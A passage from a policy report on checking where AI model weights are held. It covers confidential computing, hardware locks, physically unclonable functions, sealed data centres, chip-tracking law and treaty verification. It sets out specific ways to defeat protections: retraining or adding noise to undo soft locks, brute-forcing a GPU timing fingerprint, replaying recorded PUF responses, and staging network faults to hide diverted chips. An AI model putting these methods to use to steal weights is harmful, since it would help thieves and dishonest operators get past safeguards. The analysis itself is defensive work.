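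A correct measurement shows that the approved program started, but the program may have a bug that lets an intruder in. NVIDIA lists such vulnerabilities among the risks its design doesn't cover. An intruder inside the protected machine could read the decrypted weights and hide them in the model's answers, so outputs are still worth checking. The owner also needs to know that the measured program matches the source code the owner inspected. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a build process that produces exactly the same file each time, so that each party can build the program and compare the results.

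Nvidia says it fuses a private signing key into each GPU during manufacture and never exposes the key to software. Nvidia also issues the certificates and publishes the reference measurements. One version of Intel's service examines GPU reports locally but still gets the reference values and the certificates' status from Nvidia. If someone compromised a manufacturer's signing system, or a government forced the manufacturer to misuse it, false reports would look genuine.

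Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken protections of this kind. Chip makers have replied that their products aren't designed to resist such attacks, and that the data centre's physical security has to prevent them. Chantasantitam and colleagues make a similar assumption and exclude tapping the memory connections and swapping GPUs. This is reasonable when the owner worries about remote intruders, but it leaves a serious gap when the suspect is the operator, who controls the physical security. RAND's 2024 report calls for protection against physical attacks at its two highest security levels, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note, so confidential computing as vendors describe it doesn't meet that standard without further measures.

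### Locks that need no vendor key

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) explores ways to tie a model to its hardware when the chip has no built-in signing key. It distinguishes soft locks, which make the model slow or inaccurate on the wrong hardware, from hard locks, which make it useless there.

A soft lock exploits differences in what chips can do efficiently. Some have circuits for a particular number format, or for models in which many weights are zero. The owner retrains the model so that it works in one form and fails in another, by minimising

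L(p₁) + λ(ε − L(p₂))²

Here L(p₁) is the model's error in the permitted form and L(p₂) is its error in the forbidden form. Training lowers L(p₁) and moves L(p₂) towards a high target, ε, while λ sets the balance between the two aims.

In one test, a ten-category image classifier kept its 93% accuracy in the permitted form. When the researchers removed a quarter of its weights, accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. Locks based on number formats were less consistent. One attempt to separate two 8-bit formats failed and roughly halved the model's accuracy even in the permitted form.

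A thief has several ways around a soft lock. When the lock targeted models with half their weights removed, retraining restored most of the accuracy within about five passes through the data, though it didn't fully undo two milder versions of the lock. In some cases, adding random noise to the weights recovered much of the accuracy with almost no effort. The thief can also imitate the missing circuits in software. For a language model with 2.7 billion weights, this cut the speed from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens per second, so a thief could make up the lost speed with twice as many chips.

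Soft locks also can't distinguish between similar chips. Clifford and colleagues' comparison of chip features has identical entries for the H100 and the H200.

For a hard lock, the owner encrypts the weights with a key derived from the chip's fingerprint, a measurement that can also identify the chip. The chip repeats the measurement whenever it loads the model. Clifford and colleagues tested this on a small image classifier. Its accuracy was 95.4% with the right fingerprint, the same as before locking, and 10% with a wrong one. Unlocking took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds of processor time and was needed only at loading.

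The security of a hard lock depends on how difficult the fingerprint is to guess. One of their fingerprints is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to do a long series of additions. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. Trying them all on the small classifier would take the following processor time:

| How the owner transforms the weights | Time per guess | Time for all 2²⁰ guesses |
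|---|---|---|
| Standard encryption | 0.3 s | 3.6 days |
| Standard encryption after evening out the weights' distribution | 1.3 s | 16 days |
| Shuffling the weights into a secret order | 2.7 s | 33 days |

The last two methods take longer to break because a wrong guess produces numbers that look like real weights. The attacker has to run the model to check each guess, which would take much more computation with a large model. But even the 33-day attack would take only about eight hours on 100 processor cores.

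An attacker may be able to get the count without guessing. Every A100 is supposed to give the same count, so anyone with an A100 can measure it, and Clifford and colleagues print the value in their paper. They acknowledge that none of their locks provides security alone. Their threat model also assumes that the thief has the locked model but not the approved chip. An operator has both, and could unlock the weights on the chip and copy them from its memory.

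### Keys from a chip's own irregularities

A better fingerprint for a hard lock would differ between individual chips and have too many possible values to guess. Physically unclonable functions (PUFs) are meant to provide this by turning small manufacturing differences into a response that is repeatable on the same chip but unpredictable on any other.

A common example uses SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. When the power comes on, each SRAM cell settles at 0 or 1, and slight imbalances in the cell make one value more likely. The pattern across thousands of cells is mostly the same each time and differs from chip to chip. Clifford and colleagues cite earlier work that found this effect in Nvidia GPUs, and they say the pattern provides more than 256 bits, far too many for an attacker to try every value. The chip can derive the same key from the pattern whenever it needs it, so it doesn't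 have to store the key.

The pattern is noisy, but a decryption key has to be exact. Clifford and colleagues estimate an error rate of 5%. If each of 256 bits had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, a reading would be correct only about twice in a million attempts. Designers therefore store extra data that lets the chip correct the errors without revealing the key, though a poor design can reveal part of it.

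Many physical unclonable functions (PUFs) need special circuits, which can't be added to a finished chip. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) reviews 37 designs that need only software, focusing mainly on phones and other small devices that store models locally.

| What the software measures | Time for one response | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up state of SRAM | Milliseconds to seconds | Usually available only when the device starts |
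| Errors when reading main memory too quickly | 3 to 90 ms | Needs fine control over memory timing |
| Main memory that loses data when nothing refreshes it | 1 to 6 minutes | Too slow to repeat at every load |
| Errors in processor circuits under abnormal voltage or clock speed | Microseconds | Needs safe control over voltage and clock speed |

Of the memory methods, Li and Merchant consider reading memory too quickly the most practical for a running device. In one such design, repeated responses from the same device differed in about 6% of their bits, while responses from different devices differed in about 48%, close to the ideal of 50%. The only GPU design in the review overclocks the chip and records its errors in matrix multiplication. Its responses differed by about 10% on the same device and 56% between devices. The studies used different devices and conditions, so these figures aren't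 a fair ranking of the designs.

An owner would struggle to use any of these on a data-centre GPU that somebody else operates. Reading memory too quickly or overclocking the chip requires low-level control that Nvidia's closed firmware probably wouldn't allow without the company's help.

The more basic problem is that the operator runs the software that measures the PUF. Li and Merchant warn that an attacker who controls the operating system or drivers may be able to trigger the PUF repeatedly, record its responses and replay them later. The operator could record the response once, derive the key and decrypt the weights on any machine. In confidential computing, the signing key stays in hardware that the operator's software can't read. Software PUFs therefore seem better suited to stopping a thief who copies an encrypted file from a stolen device than to restraining the operator.

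### Models built into the chip

With any of these locks, the weights are still data that a general-purpose chip loads. A manufacturer could instead build one model's weights permanently into a chip's circuits. The Canadian company Taalas has done this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download.

Nobody could then move the model without moving the chip, and there would be no decryption key to steal. The operator couldn't load a different main model in its place. A regulator who counted the chips would also know how many copies of the model those chips could run.

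But the weights must exist as a file before the chip is made, and the factory needs them in some form to make it, so the owner has to trust the factory and everyone who held the file earlier. A well-equipped laboratory might also recover the weights by taking a chip apart layer by layer, and the owner couldn't then change a key to make the stolen copy useless. The chip also can't be updated when a better model appears. Because AI developers now release new models every few months, this approach looks more plausible for a stable model with a narrow purpose than for the newest one.

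### RAND's sealed data centre

Another extreme option is to protect the whole building. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for facilities that only run finished models and are meant to meet SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels.

The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let data pass in only one direction. An intruder who gets a malicious request into a protected part can't use the same link to bring the weights out. The communication protocols between parts are formally verified, meaning mathematically proven to follow their specification. RAND also limits each component to the features it needs, because simpler components are easier to verify.

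Such a facility addresses risks that confidential computing does not cover. Restricting physical access makes it harder to tamper with the chips, and limiting connectivity makes it harder to transfer stolen weights out. The facility is less flexible, however, because its software is fixed and few people can enter. RAND therefore recommends these data centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that they wouldn't suit most services.

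RAND now argues that operators can build these facilities with proven technology. In 2024 it considered SL5 out of reach, though the new claim covers a much narrower task than securing a whole AI company. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping next, so its confidence is based on a design that has not yet been tested by an attack on a working facility.

A sealed building also protects only the copies of the weights inside it, not any left at the training site. The model's answers still have to leave the building, so the operator would need to limit how much hidden data they could carry.

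## Use in contracts, export controls and international agreements

As of December 2026, none of the main American and European rules requires anyone to show that a model's weights stay on particular chips. Export rules cover where chips go and who uses them. Separate AI safety rules call for developers to protect their weights, but mostly rely on written descriptions of how they do it. A laboratory could put a stricter condition in a contract today, and rival governments could try to agree on one in a treaty.

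### Rules about chips

The Chip Security Act, the American bill closest to requiring some of these checks, isn't law yet. A House committee approved it 42–0 in March, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill. On December 3 the last of the lawmakers whose approval it needed agreed to include it in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass that package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

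The bill's wording appears in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June. The final text may differ, although Eastland's sources described the changes as minimal. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. Any of these could count:

- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
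- regular statements that all the chips are accounted for, from an American company that keeps continuous control of them or from another body the department considers reliable
- timed signals between the chip and a trusted landmark server
- another method that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

An exporter might therefore comply by sending someone to count chips. The bill also only requires the mechanism to show whether a chip has gone to a "destination of concern", such as China, not the chip's exact location. An operator could move GPUs from Frankfurt to Paris and still pass. A delay measurement accurate to 300 km could distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shenzhen, but checking chips in Hanoi, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, would require a closer landmark.

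If the bill becomes law this month, the department could take until late 2027 to issue its final rule. It could add stronger mechanisms after a further assessment, but these might not be required until about the end of 2030. The bill does not mention model weights.

Nvidia has acted faster than Congress. On November 30, it announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence, which already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, at "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States. It also promised to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that chips are where they should be.

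According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia had reportedly already required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to its chips. The threat of losing that access may be the main incentive to comply, since TechRadar notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties or enforcement procedure.

Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that an opt-in tool was unlikely to stop smuggling because operators could decline it. The new requirement fixes this only for the companies it covers. A researcher told Transformer that smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor that imports chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. Such a company may never run a cloud service.

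A third set of rules concerns who uses the chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, introduced a rule on remote access on November 19. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know the data centre will give companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a value of about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

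Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule applies when remote access is used to train or supply models for such companies. The evidence is mostly paperwork. BIS expects suppliers to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An activity puzzle couldn't replace those records, because it can show that a GPU is busy but not who is paying for the work.

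### Rules about weights

The United States briefly had an export control on model weights. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added one for certain advanced models whose developers keep the weights secret. It exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to King & Spalding.

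BIS announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the framework and wouldn't enforce it (A&O Shearman, *BIS Interim Final Rule*, 2026). The control stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until the November rule removed it. Even if BIS had enforced it, a licence requirement would only have made certain transfers illegal and wouldn't have produced any evidence of where the weights were.

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published frameworks. A developer can meet this kind of duty by describing its security well and honestly following that description, without giving an outsider any measurement from a chip.

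The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more specific. For the most capable models, its security measures include an internal register of every device and location where the weights are stored, and confidential computing where appropriate. The register comes closest to addressing where the weights are, but the developer keeps it, and an outsider reading it can't tell whether someone made a copy and left it out.

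### A contract, a licence and a treaty

A check that is easy to use in one setting can be almost unusable in another. The table compares plausible arrangements, which existing rules only partly reflect.

| | Laboratory's contract with a data centre | Condition in a state's licence | Treaty between rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the verifier may install | Its own serving software and key server, perhaps a timing server in the building | Reporting software or firmware, with inspectors visiting | Only equipment that both sides have examined |
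| Who bears the cost | The laboratory, through the price | Chip maker and operator; the state pays its inspectors | Each state at its own sites, with shared equipment paid for jointly |
| What a failed check leads to | No decryption key, then an inspection or the end of the contract | A report, an investigation and possibly penalties | Questions, then an inspection, and perhaps the end of the treaty |

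The laboratory that has approved 512 GPUs in Frankfurt could sign a contract that lists the chips' identifiers, allows only approved software, requires each machine to renew its permission every hour, and lets the laboratory's staff inspect the site at a day's notice. The checks would reduce its computing capacity only slightly, by the equivalent of about 20 GPUs at the average slowdown of about 3.9% that Nvidia measured for confidential computing.

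A contract can let software handle a failed check without anyone having to make an accusation. If a machine fails its identity check, the key server withholds the key, and the service runs with one fewer machine until somebody finds the fault. The laboratory would find it much harder to claim damages for a stolen model, because a failed check doesn't prove that the weights were copied, and they could be copied even if the check passed.

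A regulator could write a licence that identifies the model by the top digest of its hash tree and the chips by their serial identifiers, without having a copy of the weights. The operator would submit a signed report containing the digest and the chip identifiers whenever it loaded the model. This would be a new kind of licence, because the American rules identify chips, destinations and users but not individual models.

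Under Huizenga's text of the Chip Security Act, the final rule could require a report to BIS whenever a mechanism can't confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. The report would also cover signs of tampering. A breach would count as a violation of the main export control law and carry its existing penalties. The Commerce Department could set different mechanisms for different regions and companies, which would allow stricter checks where smuggling is more likely.

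Two rival states might agree by treaty to run their most dangerous models only at declared sites. Neither would want to install the other's software, and one of them might not trust Nvidia's certificates.

RAND's 2025 study *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A state that had secretly broken the chips' security would still have to defeat the monitoring devices and keep its staff quiet. RAND says that many of the technologies have yet to be built or tested under attack, so a treaty signed soon would have to rely heavily on inspectors and informants.

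Under proposals for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a second processor inside the chip's enclosure could either report whether the operator was following the rules or enforce them itself, which might mean stopping the chip after a failed check. A state would be unwise to accept enforcement if its rival could change the rules alone, so any update would presumably need signatures from both sides.

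Undetectable copies of a model's weights matter most under a treaty, because a state could run them on chips it had never declared. The parties would therefore have to account for chips as well as models, including chips made before the treaty. A laboratory can at least sue a dishonest data centre or take its business elsewhere, whereas a state that discovers a violation too late may have no good remedy.

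### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a regulator checks 100,000 chips once an hour, and an honest chip fails one check in 10,000. That makes 2.4 million checks and 240 false alarms a day. If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, the regulator needs 15 people working eight-hour days just to investigate honest chips. The GPU fingerprint that Tee and Happel tested misidentified 1.2% of single runs, which would mean 28,800 errors a day at this scale.

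Now suppose that smugglers have taken ten of the chips. Each fails every hourly check, so together they add 240 alarms a day, and half of all alarms are now genuine. The genuine alarms are easy to pick out because they all come from the same ten chips, while the false ones are scattered over about 240. The regulator could act only when a chip fails twice in a row. This would delay action by an hour, which hardly matters once a chip has left the country, and would cut false alarms to about one every 42 days, provided that failures are independent.

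This remedy works badly for memory tests, because an operator can reload the weights before the repeat. It would be better to count failures over a longer period:

| Chip | Expected failures in 30 days of hourly checks | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.07 | About 0.006% |
| Weights missing 1% of the time | 7.2 | About 97% |

With a limit of three failures, the regulator would wrongly flag about six compliant chips a month out of 100,000 and catch nearly all chips whose weights were missing for a total of 14 minutes a day. These figures assume that checks come at unpredictable times and that every check made while the weights are missing fails.

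They also assume that honest failures are independent, which is the weakest assumption. If a site with 5,000 chips loses its connection for an hour, all 5,000 fail together. The regulator could treat this as one event, but an operator might then stage a network fault to hide the movement of chips. Counting missing answers separately from wrong ones would help, since a network fault can explain only a missing answer.

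The number of failures a verifier can tolerate depends on the setting. For a laboratory, 240 failures a day across a large fleet would be routine maintenance, and software could handle most of them. Under a licence, they could lead to 240 reports a day to an agency that *Transformer* describes as extremely short of resources. A treaty between two rivals would need a threshold agreed in advance, because they could hardly make an accusation over every failure. Each side would then know exactly how much it could cheat without crossing that threshold.

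### Objections and replies

Chip companies have objected to the cost more forcefully than anyone else. In July 2025, industry bodies including the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet wrote to Congress about "burdensome" tracking requirements. They warned that the Chip Security Act could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals", according to *Transformer*. Eastland reports that an industry group including Nvidia had also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

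Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, replied that the necessary firmware update might cost less than a million dollars and take as little as six months. Others had said that major changes to a chip's design take two to three years, but Huizenga's text doesn't direct the department to require physical changes for location checks. Nvidia has also made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, which further weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible but not the doubts about its accuracy.

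Fleet Intelligence is free, but Richard Rudometkin of the computer supplier International Computer Concepts told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that delay may be the larger burden. His Malaysian customers had already passed background checks and now face another layer of compliance under the new export rule. He would still adopt the software if it helped get their orders approved.

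Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and the tracking bill seems to have added to their concern. Nvidia denied that its chips contain kill switches or backdoors and argued that both would be a bad idea. Supporters of location checks agree that both would be a bad idea, but reply that timing a signed message requires neither.

Huizenga's text says that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area, but it doesn't forbid the department from requiring one. Fleet Intelligence can only monitor, and customers can inspect the code they install. This is a convincing reply to concerns about kill switches in this kind of tool, but it doesn't cover hardware that enforces treaty rules itself, because that hardware is designed to be able to stop a chip.

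Nvidia worries that foreign customers will stop trusting chips that report on them. According to Transformer, delay measurements don't reveal a chip's exact location or expose the data it processes. The bill would also require the department to explain how its rules apply in countries with strict privacy or data-localisation laws.

That answers the objection for location, but the checks that provide evidence about weights are more intrusive. Returning blocks of a model reveals the model over time, and replaying answers requires a record of what users asked. Even Fleet Intelligence collects detailed readings of how busy each GPU is, which could reveal something about a customer's business. A fair agreement would limit who sees these readings and how long they keep them.

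*Dependence on one vendor.* Critics of the Chip Security Act argue that foreign buyers might switch to suppliers such as China's Huawei, reducing Washington's influence over AI hardware. *Transformer* replied in 2025 that Chinese chips were still far behind in quality and scale. The bill also lets the department waive its requirements if they burden American competitiveness too heavily and other conditions are met.

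Regulators have their own reason to worry about relying on Nvidia, which sells the chips, issues their certificates and runs the service that reports on them. American and Singaporean authorities have spent more than a year investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, over suspected diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one" of the GPUs at Megaspeed. He may be right, but a regulator shouldn't have to rely on the seller's word. Independent inspections and regulator-run landmarks would reduce that dependence, but the regulator would still need Nvidia's certificates for signed reports.
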